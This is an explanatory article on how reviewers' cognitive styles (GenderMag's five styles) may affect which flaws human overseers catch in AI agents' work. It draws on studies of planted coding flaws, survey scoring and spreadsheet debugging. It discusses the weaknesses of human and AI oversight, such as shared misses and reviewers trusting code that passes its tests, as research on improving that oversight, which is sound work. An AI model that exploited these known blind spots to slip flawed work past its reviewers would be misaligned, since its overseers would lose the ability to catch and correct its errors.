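# Cognitive Style Diversity Among Human Overseers of AI and the Failures They Catch

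## What overseers look for and how their thinking styles differ

People who oversee an AI system examine its outputs, actions or reasoning to find problems. Some read everything before they judge anything, while others investigate the first thing that looks odd. Overseers also differ in how far they trust their own technical ability and how readily they rely on something unproven. Researchers call such a habitual way of approaching a problem a cognitive style, or sometimes a problem-solving style. Cognitive style diversity is the mix of these styles in a group of overseers. The hope is that people who look in different ways will overlook different things.

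An AI agent is a program that plans and carries out a task on its own, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Suppose an agent writes the billing code for a club and logs its sixty steps, and two equally skilled programmers check the work. Karim reads the task brief and the whole log before he runs anything. He notices that the agent never dealt with refunds, although the brief says they reduce what a member owes. He also reads step nine, where a test on a cancelled charge failed and then passed on a second run, but he sees that it passed in the end and reads on. Ingrid stops at step nine and reruns the test with other dates. She finds that the code bills members for charges cancelled on the last day of a month. She reports this bug but never gets as far as the refunds.

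The case is invented, but the refund flaw comes from an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me*. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted it in one of the short Python tasks that 36 people completed with a coding agent. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, but passed the automatic checks. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose the flaw. Testing a charge with an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should be zero, and so would reading the code.

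### Failures, flaws and shared misses

Karim and Ingrid are overseers, or reviewers. Together they form a pool, which means all the reviewers whose findings on one system are combined, even if they never meet. Ingrid started with a failure, meaning visible wrong behaviour, and worked back to the flaw that caused it (researchers also call a flaw a fault or bug). Karim found his flaw without seeing a failure. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) takes this distinction from software engineering and uses it in a study where people assessed an AI agent playing a strategy game. It defines a failure as a visible decision that a particular user judges inadequate, and a fault as the erroneous reasoning behind that decision.

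Whether an incomplete result counts as a failure can depend on the particular user. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed twelve employees of a large technology firm supervising Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In one session, the agent was asked to collect every tuna appetizer on a recipe site and returned five of the six. The participant noticed but decided that five was probably good enough. Scoring that session by reported failures would record a miss, even though the participant had seen the problem.

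A shared miss is a flaw that several reviewers all miss. Some shared misses happen by chance, because every reviewer makes mistakes. Misses are correlated when reviewers share them more often than their average detection rates predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's old finding that human teams working independently still make correlated mistakes, and Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some inputs are hard for everyone. Difficulty varied widely in the coding experiment. Participants resolved the refund flaw 75% of the time but a flaw in another task, called Conflicts, only 8% of the time, so most pairs of participants would both have missed the Conflicts flaw.

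### Why this matters for AI agents

The usual remedy for a fallible reviewer is to add a second, who helps only by catching flaws the first one missed. Catching those flaws matters more now that AI systems take actions instead of only answering questions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an agent's wrong action can be harmful or irreversible, and that developers cannot list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, which leaves many errors for people to catch while the system runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation.

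Human overseers have some habits in common. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one company. The developers described four kinds of oversight work: setting limits beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched the agent run. When reviewing, they took shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did, or treating passed tests as proof that the code was right. If most developers take the same shortcut, they will miss the same errors where it fails.

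The flaws planted in the coding experiment were designed to pass the supplied checks, so the experiment directly tested the habit of trusting such checks. Participants left 43 of the 71 flaws unresolved. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the solution met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, and people that confident have little reason to ask for a second opinion.

In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied evaluators who know that a model is usually right, and warned that human biases can then produce systematic errors, which the next reviewer is liable to repeat. They also reanalysed earlier, more hopeful results and concluded that these were probably due in part to evaluators knowing things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. Giving the second review to another AI model does not remove the problem either. *Great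 Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

### The five styles

The best-developed description of people's styles of using technology comes from inclusive software design, which tries to make products work for people who approach them differently. *GenderMag* (Burnett, Stumpf and colleagues, 2016) draws five styles from research on gender and problem solving, and uses them in a method for finding where software serves some users worse than others. Each style is a continuous range, with two fictional users, Abi and Tim, at opposite ends and a third, Pat, who has a mixture.

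| Style | Abi's end | Tim's end |
|---|---|---|
| Information processing | Comprehensive: gathers everything, then acts on it in a batch | Selective: follows the first promising lead and backtracks if needed |
| Computer self-efficacy | Lower than peers: doubts success at unfamiliar computing tasks | Higher than peers: expects to succeed |
| Attitude toward risk | Risk-averse: keeps to familiar features with predictable costs | Risk-tolerant: will use features that may not work |
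| Motivations | Task-oriented: wants what the technology accomplishes | Technology-oriented: enjoys the technology for itself |
| Learning style | By process: tutorials and step-by-step guides | By tinkering: tries features out, sometimes to excess |

GenderMag's published personas illustrate the range of information processing styles. Abi scans the whole inbox before answering any email, which requires an extra pass. Tim answers each message as he reads it and sometimes has to send a correction because a later message changed things. Karim shares Abi's style, and Ingrid shares Tim's. Burnett and colleagues hold that each style has its own advantages but works less well when the software does not support it.

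Computer self-efficacy is a belief about oneself, and it shows most when something goes wrong. Abi tends to take the blame and may give up, while Tim blames the software vendor. One guess is that a reviewer like Abi could dismiss a real flaw as their own misreading of the brief, which would lower recall, the share of existing flaws that a reviewer reports. Another is that a reviewer like Tim could report a flaw that is really their own misreading, which would lower precision, the share of reports that turn out to be real flaws.

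It is harder to predict what a reviewer will catch from their attitude toward risk alone. In *An LLM's Attempts to Adapt to Diverse Software Engineers' Problem-Solving Styles*, Anderson, Piorkowski and colleagues (2025) count wasted time, failure at the task and loss of control over one's data as risks. A risk-averse reviewer might distrust the agent and check more, but might also avoid an unfamiliar debugging tool because learning it could waste an afternoon, and so miss a flaw that the tool would have exposed.

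Information processing, self-efficacy and attitude toward risk matter most for oversight because they most directly affect how much a reviewer looks at and whether they follow up on a suspicion. Motivations and learning style have more to do with why people take up a tool and how they master it. This ranking is a judgement about review work, and the GenderMag method itself uses all five.

### What style is not

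Ability is easy to confuse with style. To avoid this, GenderMag's designers gave Abi, Pat and Tim the same job and made them equally comfortable with mathematics and with the technology they regularly use. Burnett and colleagues also describe a 2007 study of experienced Excel users in which women's self-efficacy predicted whether they succeeded at the task, but not how well they understood the software's features. Men's self-efficacy did not predict their success. So people's beliefs about their ability can affect their results without being a measure of that ability.

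Skill matters in its own right. In the coding experiment, self-described beginners resolved 16.7% of the hidden flaws, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%. The beginner and advanced groups were small (six and seven people), but the trend was statistically significant. Neither experience with agentic tools nor gender was associated with performance in this way. Dissanayake and colleagues did not measure cognitive style, so someone assembling a pool of overseers cannot use their results to decide whether to prefer a mix of styles over a few better programmers.

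Subject expertise and lived experience are distinct from thinking style. Another task from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues was to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, and residency affects the price. A local parent might well catch that assumption, whether they read logs in order or jump around.

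*Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans* (Anderson, Li and colleagues, 2021) treats demographic diversity as a mix of characteristics such as age or gender, and cognitive diversity as a mix of ways of doing intellectual work. The two are correlated. Comprehensive processing is more common among women and selective processing among men, but anyone can have either style. *How to measure diversity actionably in technology* (Hamid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) reports that most people who fill in the GenderMag questionnaire have some values nearer Abi's and some nearer Tim's. A pool of overseers balanced by gender may therefore be less varied in cognitive style than it looks.

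Differences in circumstances can also look like differences in style. One developer in the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues said of agent-written code, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another looked at the plan and did not care what the agent did in between. But the first was talking about serious engineering inside a larger system, while the second gave agents this freedom on code built from scratch, such as prototypes. Each might review as the other did if they swapped jobs. People also vary from one task to the next. Sixteen participants in the coding experiment caught one hidden flaw and missed another, and on average they rated their checking as more thorough on the task where they succeeded. Because a style is a tendency over many occasions, a single review is weak evidence of it.

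### Five claims in a row

The case for mixing styles depends on a chain.

1. People's cognitive styles differ.
2. Reviewers with different styles therefore behave differently during a review.
3. Because they behave differently, they find different flaws.
4. A pool that mixes them therefore has fewer shared misses.
5. The pool's final report contains what its members found.

Each link needs its own evidence, because any of them can fail while the earlier ones hold. The first is well supported, but people often wrongly cite the evidence for it as support for the third. Anderson, Li and colleagues grouped 1,016 users of AI-powered office software by thinking style and found many differences in how they felt about the products. *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs* (Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2025) reports that three product teams found 83 instances of "AI inclusivity bugs", which are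 barriers that shut some users out of a product, not mistakes in the AI's decisions. Neither study shows that comprehensive and selective readers catch different errors.

In 65 of the 71 hidden-flaw tasks in the coding experiment, participants did some checking beyond the required test. They aimed that checking at a risk specific to the task in only 40 tasks and produced evidence that could reveal the flaw in only 35. Two reviewers can check in quite different ways without either producing such evidence.

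The aquarium task comes closer to supporting the third claim. Three participants noticed that ticket prices changed from day to day, and two others noticed the assumption about residency. But the researchers had not measured anyone's thinking style, and luck played a part. One of the two who caught the residency assumption did so because the agent raised it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

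That bears on the fourth claim too, since reviewers differ a good deal even when nobody has chosen them for their differences. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific paper reviews, a second human reviewer made only 25.8% of the criticisms that the first had made. Adding almost any competent person to a pool will bring in something new. A mixed pool should therefore be compared with an equally large pool of equally skilled reviewers who have similar thinking styles, not with a lone reviewer. Mixing styles also doesn't help with a flaw that is equally hard to catch whatever the reviewer's style, as the one in Conflicts may have been.

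An overseer can notice a problem and still not act on it. One participant in the Magentic-UI study saw that the agent had left the aquarium's official website, remarked that this rather defeated the point, and trusted the answer anyway. In a pool of reviewers, a finding can also be lost when somebody merges the reports and decides what to do with a flaw that only one reviewer mentions. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) argues that agreement between two AI overseers is useful only to the extent that their errors differ. An editor who keeps only what several reviewers agree on will discard both Karim's report about refunds and Ingrid's about cancelled charges.

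## Measuring the styles of reviewers

Anyone who watched Karim and Ingrid work would see that he reads everything first and she chases the first oddity. Someone picking ten reviewers from forty applicants can't watch them all, and will probably use a questionnaire instead. The obvious choice for the five styles described above is the GenderMag survey, which Hamid and colleagues published in 2024 with its scoring rules.

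### Scoring the survey

The survey has 14 numbered items, all statements that people rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Item 1 has seven parts, so each person gives 20 answers. The seven parts are about whether the person could use a given kind of technology under various conditions, such as with nobody around to help, or after someone has shown them how. Those parts and item 2 measure computer self-efficacy. The other twelve items measure motivations, learning style, information processing and attitude toward risk, with three items for each.

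Many items have a blank for the kind of technology, which an organiser might fill with "AI agents". Every applicant should get the same wording, because a person can be confident with spreadsheets but not with agents.

Scoring takes four steps:

1. Reverse the answers to items 2 and 9 to 13 by subtracting them from 10, so that a high number always points to Tim's end of the range.
2. Add up the answers for each style.
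3. Find the median of each sum in the peer group, which normally means the people recruited for the study.
4. Label everyone above the median Tim-like and everyone below it Abi-like. A person exactly on the median can go either way, or get a third label, Pat-like.

Each person ends up with a profile of five labels. Here is how an invented reviewer, Noor, would score on risk.

| Item | Noor's answer | Points |
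|---|---|---|
| 12. Avoids "advanced" buttons or sections | 6 | 4 |
| 13. Avoids dangerous or risky activities | 7 | 3 |
| 14. Uses features that haven't been proven to work, despite the risks | 5 | 5 |
| Sum | | 12 |

Suppose Noor joins four security testers whose sums are 15, 17, 20 and 23. The median of the five is 17, so Noor counts as risk-averse. If she instead joins four retired volunteers with sums of 6, 8, 9 and 16, the median is 9 and she counts as risk-tolerant, even though her answers are the same.

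Real studies face the same choice of peer group. In their 2021 survey of office software users, Anderson and colleagues scored everyone twice, once against the people in the same experiment and once against the whole sample. They also scored risk in the opposite direction, so a high sum meant the person was risk-averse. Checking each study's scoring key helps avoid misreading such differences when comparing scores.

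### How far to trust the answers

Much of the evidence for the survey comes from Microsoft, where a product team gave it to 500 men and 500 women among the company's customers in 2015. Hamid and colleagues then checked whether the answers meant to measure one style agreed with each other. They used Cronbach's alpha, which for items that vary by similar amounts is

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. Alpha is 0 when the answers are unrelated and approaches 1 when they rise and fall together. It came out above 0.8 for information processing and self-efficacy, above 0.7 for risk and motivations, and at 0.691 for learning style. By convention 0.8 is good and 0.7 acceptable, and some researchers accept 0.6.

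Alpha also rises with the number of items, and these figures may not describe the current short survey. Hamid and colleagues list removing questions as a step after the alpha tests. Anderson and colleagues used a version with 36 questions, seven of them about risk. If seven items produced an alpha of 0.7, three items with the same average correlation would produce only 0.5.

A later study, *Measuring SES-related traits relating to technology usage* (Chikezie, Chenpaiseng and colleagues, 2025), is somewhat reassuring. It gave lightly reworded versions of the three risk items to 522 students. The items scored 0.73 on a related measure, composite reliability, which is within the accepted range. But the item about features that "haven't been proven to work" had a loading (how closely an item follows whatever the group of items has in common) of only 0.49, below the usual cut-off of 0.6. Chikezie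 and colleagues kept it for theoretical reasons. The low loading is a problem for anyone choosing overseers, because relying on something unproven is the kind of risk that matters most with an AI agent.

The shortened self-efficacy scale has only four items, with a very high composite reliability of 0.92. Three of the four are about using software after watching or getting help from someone else. A reviewer alone with an unfamiliar agent may have no such help, so the full set, which also covers having nobody around, seems better for oversight.

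People can answer a survey consistently and still be wrong about how they work. *How to Debug Inclusivity Bugs?* (Guizani, Steinmacher et al., 2022) compared the survey with what people said while working. Eighteen newcomers to open-source software thought aloud during tasks such as finding an issue to work on. Whenever a participant ran into one of six known barriers, the researchers coded the styles expressed in their remarks. The coded style matched the survey label in 78% of cases.

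If remarks and labels were unrelated, about half would have matched, since the survey had split the participants almost evenly. So the survey does seem to measure something real. However, 40 of the 51 coded styles were Abi-like, so a rule that called everybody Abi-like would also have matched 78% of them. The other 11 were Tim-like, which is too few to show that the survey identifies Tim-like people. The study also recorded styles only when the software hindered someone, and it did not test whether style predicts which flaws a person finds.

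Hamid and colleagues do not mention giving the survey to the same people twice when they describe how they validated it, so we do not know how many reviewers would get a different label if they took it again a month later.

### Gender as a shortcut

Styles cluster by gender partly because GenderMag's designers took them from research on how men and women differ, but the clustering also appears in new samples. In the survey by Anderson and colleagues, 262 of 518 women had three or more Abi-like styles, compared with 161 of 469 men, a highly significant difference.

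Gender is still a poor basis for guessing a person's cognitive styles. Guessing that every woman in that sample had mostly Abi-like styles and every man mostly Tim-like ones would be right for 570 of the 987 people. Guessing that everyone had mostly Tim-like styles would be right for 564, so knowing people's gender adds only six correct guesses.

Guessing a single style from demographics can be even less reliable. Earlier research had found comprehensive processing to be more common among women, but Anderson and colleagues found no gender difference in information processing at any age. The gender gap in self-efficacy was almost absent among people aged 18 to 24 and grew with age. Men became more risk-averse as they got older, while women became less so. Chikezie and colleagues add that self-efficacy and attitude toward risk also vary with socioeconomic status. Asking each applicant twenty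 questions takes little effort and avoids this guesswork.

### Instruments from team research

People who study teams have often used other instruments, and their results don't transfer directly to GenderMag's styles.

| Instrument | What it covers | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| GenderMag survey | Using technology, making decisions, taking risks | Five scores, read against peers |
| Index of Learning Styles | Taking in and working through information | Four scores, from balanced to strong |
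| Myers-Briggs Type Indicator | Personality preferences | One of 16 types |
| Object and spatial visualisation | Kinds of mental imagery | A score for each kind |

Goswami, Walia and Singh (2015), in *Using Learning Styles of Software Professionals to Improve their Inspection Team Performance*, used the Index of Learning Styles to form hypothetical inspection teams. The index has 44 questions, 11 for each of four dimensions. The dimensions are whether a person prefers concrete facts (sensing) or ideas (intuitive), prefers pictures (visual) or words (verbal), thinks by trying things out (active) or before trying them (reflective), and goes step by step (sequential) or starts from the whole (global).

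The score on a dimension is the difference between the two counts of answers. Someone who gives ten visual answers and one verbal answer scores 9 towards visual, a strong preference. Scores of 1 or 3 count as balanced, and 5 or 7 as moderate. Among ten professionals whose scores Goswami and colleagues published, two gave 11 visual answers and no verbal ones, while two others gave six visual and five verbal. All four lean visual, but it would be a mistake to treat them as alike. Unlike a GenderMag label, these scores stay the same when the peer group changes.

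The sequential and global dimension looks closest to the difference between Karim and Ingrid, but it isn't the same, because a global reviewer might either read the whole log or skim it to get the overall picture.

The Myers-Briggs indicator sorts people on four either-or preferences: extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving. Someone near the middle of a scale can become a different type by changing an answer or two. According to Goswami and colleagues, earlier attempts to build better inspection teams with the indicator had limited success because it measures personality rather than how people take in information. Their explanation may be right, but they were arguing for a rival instrument.

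Object visualisers picture things in vivid detail, while spatial visualisers are better at picturing layouts and movement. An object visualiser might notice a wrong icon in a screenshot, while a spatial visualiser might notice that an agent had moved files to the wrong place. Researchers can identify a reviewer's style with questionnaires or with tasks such as mentally rotating a shape. The tasks don't rely on self-report, but they measure ability. Reviewers chosen with them will therefore differ in ability as well as style, and any improvement in the team's performance could come from either.

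### The case against learning styles

Learning styles have a bad reputation among psychologists, largely because of *Learning Styles*, a review by Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008). The review examined the popular claim that teachers should diagnose each student's style and teach to match it. People do have preferences about how they study, but the question is whether they learn more when the teaching fits those preferences.

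Matching lessons to learning styles helps only if the best method for one group is not the best for the other. Suppose visual learners score 80 after a lesson with diagrams and 70 after one with text, and verbal learners score 75 and 65. Both groups did better with diagrams, so the school should give everyone diagrams. Pashler and colleagues looked for studies in which the best method reversed between groups and concluded that this core evidence was missing. Some studies with suitable methods had found no such reversal. Many versions of the idea, they added, had never been properly tested and so had not been refuted.

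Their criticism undermines any plan to catch more flaws by giving "visual" reviewers a flowchart of an agent's actions and "verbal" reviewers a written summary. It also removes one of Goswami and colleagues' reasons for their work, since they took it as proven that people process information better in their preferred style. A reviewing organisation can test whether flowcharts help by giving both formats to both kinds of reviewer and counting the flaws they find with each.

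Using the scores to put together a mixed pool makes sense only if people with different scores find different flaws. That could be true even if nobody learns better in their preferred format, and the review by Pashler and colleagues gives no reason to believe or doubt it.

A second criticism does apply to mixed pools. Willingham, Hughes and Dobolyi (2015), in *The Generalist's Corner*, point out that a person's style should be consistent, and that most instruments for measuring learning styles are unreliable. An organiser who uses unreliable scores to mix people is partly mixing them at random. Steubing (2013), in a summary of *Learning Styles*, mentions a 2004 count of 71 competing schemes. Evidence that one of them is reliable doesn't show that the others are, and GenderMag's survey likewise needs its own evidence of reliability.

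### When to keep the full scores

A median split helps researchers invite people with a range of styles or divide them into comparable groups. Kerr, Parasrampuria and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Inclusivity in AI Coding Assistants*, used the survey to choose students for a study of people's experiences with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Of 39 volunteers, 20 took part, ten with a comprehensive style and ten with a selective one. Kerr and colleagues warn that people near the median may differ little even when they are labelled differently.

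A median split also divides almost any group roughly in half. Ten reviewers with nearly identical habits would still be labelled as a mixture of Abi-like and Tim-like, so balanced labels don't prove that a pool is varied. The sums are more informative. If four reviewers have risk sums of 14, 15, 16 and 26, a median split separates the second from the third and groups the third with the fourth, even though 16 is much closer to 15 than to 26. An organiser should check how widely the sums are spread, preferably by comparing them with those of a larger group, and keep them on file, because new recruits can shift the median and change existing reviewers' labels.

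Full scores matter most when the aim is to find out whether style is related to the flaws people find. If scores follow a bell curve, splitting them at the median shrinks their correlation with anything else by about a fifth. A true correlation of 0.30 would show up as 0.24, and detecting it would take over 50% more reviewers. *No Two Developers Think Alike* (Richards, Alves de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) kept the full scores of its 27 participants for this kind of analysis. *From Generic to Personalized* (2026), a study of explanations in code review, instead used five questions to sort developers into Abi or Tim. This is quick, but with only five questions for five styles, a careless answer is hard to notice.

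Careless answers are worth checking for because a summed score can hide them. Chikezie and colleagues removed three students who had given the same answer to every question, even to questions that contradicted each other, and a fourth who had done so on all but one. Someone who answers 9 throughout the GenderMag survey gets a risk sum of 11 out of 27, which looks ordinary if only the sum is kept. Missing answers can also distort the sums. In the seven-item version, someone who answers 9 to three questions and "I don't know" to the other four gets 27, while someone who answers 4 to all seven gets 28. Anderson and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each sum by the share of questions answered, which raises the first person's score to 63.

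Answers from honest and attentive people can also mislead. Applicants who think the job depends on the survey have a reason to claim more confidence than they feel, so it is better to select for skill first and ask about style afterwards. The information processing items are about decisions in general, and one is about comparison shopping, so a person might research a washing machine for weeks and still skim an agent's log. If the review tool records which steps people open and in what order, a few ordinary reviews will show whether their answers match how they review.

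## How style changes what one reviewer does and finds

A style score helps an organiser only if it predicts what people do during a review and what they find. Style could affect what a reviewer reads, which tools they try, when they stop looking and whether they report a doubt. Spreadsheet experiments provide fair evidence that style affects which tools people use, but the evidence that it affects which flaws they find is much weaker.

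### Information processing

Suppose Karim and Ingrid each have half an hour to review the billing agent's sixty-step log, and each step takes twenty seconds to read. Karim reads the whole log in twenty minutes and has ten left for testing. Ingrid stops reading after step nine, three minutes in, and has twenty-seven minutes left to investigate.

Karim's approach suits omissions. Nothing in the log shows where the refunds should have been, so a reviewer will probably notice the gap only by comparing the whole log with the whole brief. His approach also suits contradictions between steps far apart in the log. But by the time he starts testing, he has read another fifty-one steps since the failed test, and the second run seems to have settled the matter. Ingrid's approach suits flaws that take several experiments to expose, such as a billing error that occurs only on the last day of a month.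 But she has committed herself to the first lead she found, and if it is a false alarm, she may spend most of her half hour on it.

Karim stops when he runs out of material or time, while Ingrid stops when she has explained what puzzled her. If finding one bug feels like finishing the job, she will leave fifty-one steps unread. Karim can save his doubts until the end and drop those that a later step explains. This should raise his precision, but he may run out of time before he has written them all up. Ingrid reports at once and may have to withdraw a report later.

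How much their findings differ depends a lot on the time they have. Given two hours, either reviewer could read everything and test everything suspicious, and their findings might be the same.

In 2021, Anderson and colleagues sorted 1,016 people by style, providing some data on information processing and AI. Each person had taken part in one of 16 experiments and read two descriptions of an AI feature in office software. One feature followed a published design guideline and the other broke it. For example, in the experiment on making clear what a system can do, one description of a presentation coach listed what it would comment on, such as speaking speed and filler words, while the other included only a promise to improve the user's presentation style.

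Participants rated how they would expect to feel about each product, without using either one, on ten statements such as "I would trust the product." Anderson and colleagues then compared the ratings of people at opposite ends of each style and found 112 differences in 15 of the 16 experiments.

All 112 differences are in expected user experience, not in flaws found. Someone who distrusts a product might examine it more closely, or might refuse to use it.

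| Style | Differences | Cases where the Abi-like end gave lower ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude toward risk | 33 | 30 |
| Information processing | 19 | 9 |
| Self-efficacy, learning style and motivations together | 60 | 56 |

The 19 differences for information processing split almost evenly, so neither comprehensive nor selective people were generally harder to please. These differences may not mean much, because about 8 to 16 would be expected by chance even if information processing had no effect. Each style was tested on ten statements in each of 16 experiments, giving 160 chances to find a difference. Anderson and colleagues counted one if the ratings of either product differed at the 5% level, without correcting for the number of tests. The 33 differences for attitude toward risk are harder to attribute to chance, especially as nearly all of them are in the same direction.

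### Self-efficacy

A reviewer who expects to fail with an unfamiliar tool has little reason to open it. They use a method they already know, such as reading the output by eye, and miss the evidence the tool would have shown them. If they also blame themselves when a number looks wrong, as Abi would, they stop searching and don't report their doubt. A confident reviewer is more likely to open the tool and keep searching, sometimes for too long.

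*Effectiveness of end-user debugging software features* (Beckwith, Burnett and colleagues, 2005) tested the part of this account that concerns tools. Twenty-seven men and 24 women worked on two spreadsheets, a grade book and a payroll, each with five seeded faults. The software let them tick a value that looked right or put an X on one that looked wrong. After an X, it shaded the cells most likely to contain the cause. The tutorial taught the ticks but not the X-marks, so participants had to decide whether the X-marks were worth learning.

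The women had lower self-efficacy on average, and they were slower to try the new features and less likely to keep using them. They were more likely to fear that learning the X-marks would take too long, yet they learned them as well as the men did, so their lower use of the features seems to come from belief rather than ability.

But low self-efficacy did not affect everyone in the same way. *Gender HCI Issues in End-User Software Engineering Environments* (Beckwith, Burnett and Wiedenbeck, 2007), a short summary of the authors' experiments, reports that self-efficacy predicted how effectively women used the ticks, but not how effectively men did. Men with low self-efficacy were as likely to use the features as confident men. There were only a few such men, so the contrast is uncertain. Still, an organiser shouldn't assume that every reviewer with a low score will avoid new tools.

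Men and women fixed about the same number of seeded faults, but more women introduced new bugs that they never fixed. This was probably because they relied on editing formulas, which was the only way to introduce a bug. The 2005 paper concludes that differences in self-efficacy and feature use can reduce women's effectiveness. That conclusion is based on the new bugs and on the finding that people who used the features well fixed more faults.

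Overseers who repair an agent's code by hand can also add flaws, and counting the seeded flaws they catch will not reveal the new ones. Anyone testing a pool of reviewers who may edit as well as report should check the final product for new errors.

In *Tinkering and Gender in End-User Programmers’ Debugging*, Beckwith, Kissinger and colleagues (2006) gave the same spreadsheets and faults to another 36 men and 40 women, allowing 22 minutes for the grade book and 35 for the payroll. Participants first answered ten questions about their self-efficacy, such as whether they could find and fix errors with nobody to tell them what to do. People with higher scores tested more of the spreadsheet, and people who tested more fixed more bugs.

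Each of these links is real but imperfect. Self-efficacy accounted for 9% of the variation in how much people tested, and testing accounted for 44% of the variation in bugs fixed among the men and 22% among the women. If self-efficacy affected bug fixing only through the amount of testing, it would account for roughly 2% to 4% of the variation in bugs fixed. An organiser who chose reviewers by their self-efficacy scores would gain very little.

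The measure of testing shows how much of the spreadsheet's logic people have judged, but it counts a tick on a wrong value as much as a tick on a right one. This matters for oversight because the share of an agent's log that a reviewer has marked as checked has the same weakness.

### Tinkering and pausing

The 2006 experiment was mainly about tinkering, which is trying things out to see what happens. The idea came from an earlier session in which people thought aloud while they worked. One man said he would put range checks on everything in his spreadsheet. "I don't even know if this is really necessary, but it's fun," he said. According to Beckwith and colleagues, he soon saw a practical use for the checks, and they helped him find and fix a bug. A reviewer who used only the features that seemed necessary might never have turned them on.

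The researchers counted tinkering as each time someone turned a feature on and then immediately off again. They also compared two versions of the software. In the simple version, marking a value took one click. The supportive version took more clicks but gave longer explanations and could suggest test inputs. It also had two extra marks, one for values that seemed maybe right and one for values that seemed maybe wrong, which the researchers hoped would reassure people who lacked confidence.

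| Group | Tinkering, average per person | Bugs fixed, average out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Men, simple version | 27.3 | 5.9 |
| Men, supportive version | 10.1 | 6.5 |
| Women, simple version | 13.7 | 6.3 |
| Women, supportive version | 11.7 | 5.3 |

Men using the simple version tinkered about twice as much as women using it, but the extra tinkering didn't help them. The differences in bugs fixed are small enough to be due to chance.

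Tinkering was related to success in opposite ways for men and women. Women who tinkered in more separate bouts tested more of the spreadsheet, and women who tested more fixed more bugs. Men who tinkered most within each bout fixed fewer bugs. Repetition may be part of the reason. Nearly 17% of the tinkering by men using the simple version consisted of switching the same feature on and off in the same cell, from which they could learn nothing new, and one man who worked like this fixed none of the ten bugs. The men who repeated themselves most also understood the X-marks least.

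Beckwith and colleagues also counted pauses of three seconds or more after an action. Women paused 220 times on average and men 190. People of either gender fixed more bugs if they paused more often, although the number of pauses accounted for only 7% of the variation. The researchers' explanation is that people who pause think about what the software has just shown them. They borrowed the idea from research in schools, where students think more critically about an answer when a few seconds of silence follow it.

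Longer pauses, however, went with fewer bugs fixed, so the pauses may reflect how well the work was going. In a session with a time limit, someone who works steadily will have many short pauses, while someone who is stuck will have a few long ones. The recordings show when people did nothing but not what they were thinking, so telling reviewers to pause more often might help or might just slow them down.

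The lesson about repetition also does not fully apply to AI agents. A spreadsheet responds the same way every time, but an agent may behave differently on a second run, so a reviewer who repeats an unchanged test can learn that the agent is unreliable. Repeatedly reopening the same entry in a finished log would still be a poor use of time.

Women who used the supportive version had significantly lower self-efficacy at the end of the session than at the beginning, while the other groups changed little. Among these women, self-efficacy fell most in those who tinkered most within each bout. The two versions differed in several ways, so the extra marks may not be the cause. A "not sure" button is still an obvious way to collect doubts that a hesitant reviewer would otherwise keep quiet about. But an organisation that adds one should count the doubts people report with and without it, because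 the 2006 version was also meant to help, and self-efficacy fell among the women who used it.

If an hour or so with a complicated tool can lower someone's self-efficacy, a questionnaire score from the day they applied may no longer describe them after a month of reviewing agents.

### Attitude toward risk

A cautious reviewer may check an agent's work closely and still avoid an unfamiliar tool. Anderson and colleagues link this kind of reluctance to Alan Blackwell's 2002 theory of attention investment. In this theory, people weigh the time a feature will take against the time it could save, and consider the risk that it will save none.

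A debugging tool might take 15 minutes to learn and have a 50% chance of saving 40 minutes. Learning it would save a reviewer a net 5 minutes on average. A risk-tolerant reviewer may accept those odds, while a risk-averse one may refuse because half the time the 15 minutes would be wasted.

Reviewers also take a risk when they decide whether to report a doubt. They may look foolish if they raise it, or let a harmful error through if they don't. Which risk feels greater probably depends on how the organisation treats false alarms, so a risk-averse reviewer could report everything in one company and almost nothing in another.

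Some of the ratings that Anderson and colleagues analysed show that cautious people worry about being in control. In one experiment, one product had a button that explained why the AI had done something, and another product offered no explanation. Risk-averse people made up 61% of those who would not feel in control of the product without the button, while risk-tolerant people made up 67% of those who would feel in control without it. The button helped both groups, but most of the people who still did not feel in control were risk-averse. The description mentioned the button without showing an explanation, and Anderson and colleagues suggest that cautious people may have wanted to see one before they felt reassured.

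The largest gaps came from an experiment on software that displays information relevant to what the user is doing. Risk-averse people were more suspicious of both versions of the software by more than 1.3 standard deviations, where 0.8 counts as a large difference. One of them feared that the product was taking data from other software and from the user's browsing history, which is a worry about privacy rather than about whether the output is correct. A suspicious reviewer may therefore look for different problems from a trusting one, such as an agent opening files it did not need, and may be no better at spotting an arithmetic mistake. This is a guess, but a reviewing organisation could test it by planting both kinds of flaw in the work it gives reviewers.

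Risk-averse people were sometimes more comfortable than risk-tolerant people. When a product hid the button for switching on its AI feature, the risk-averse people felt more in control, perhaps because a less noticeable feature seemed less threatening.

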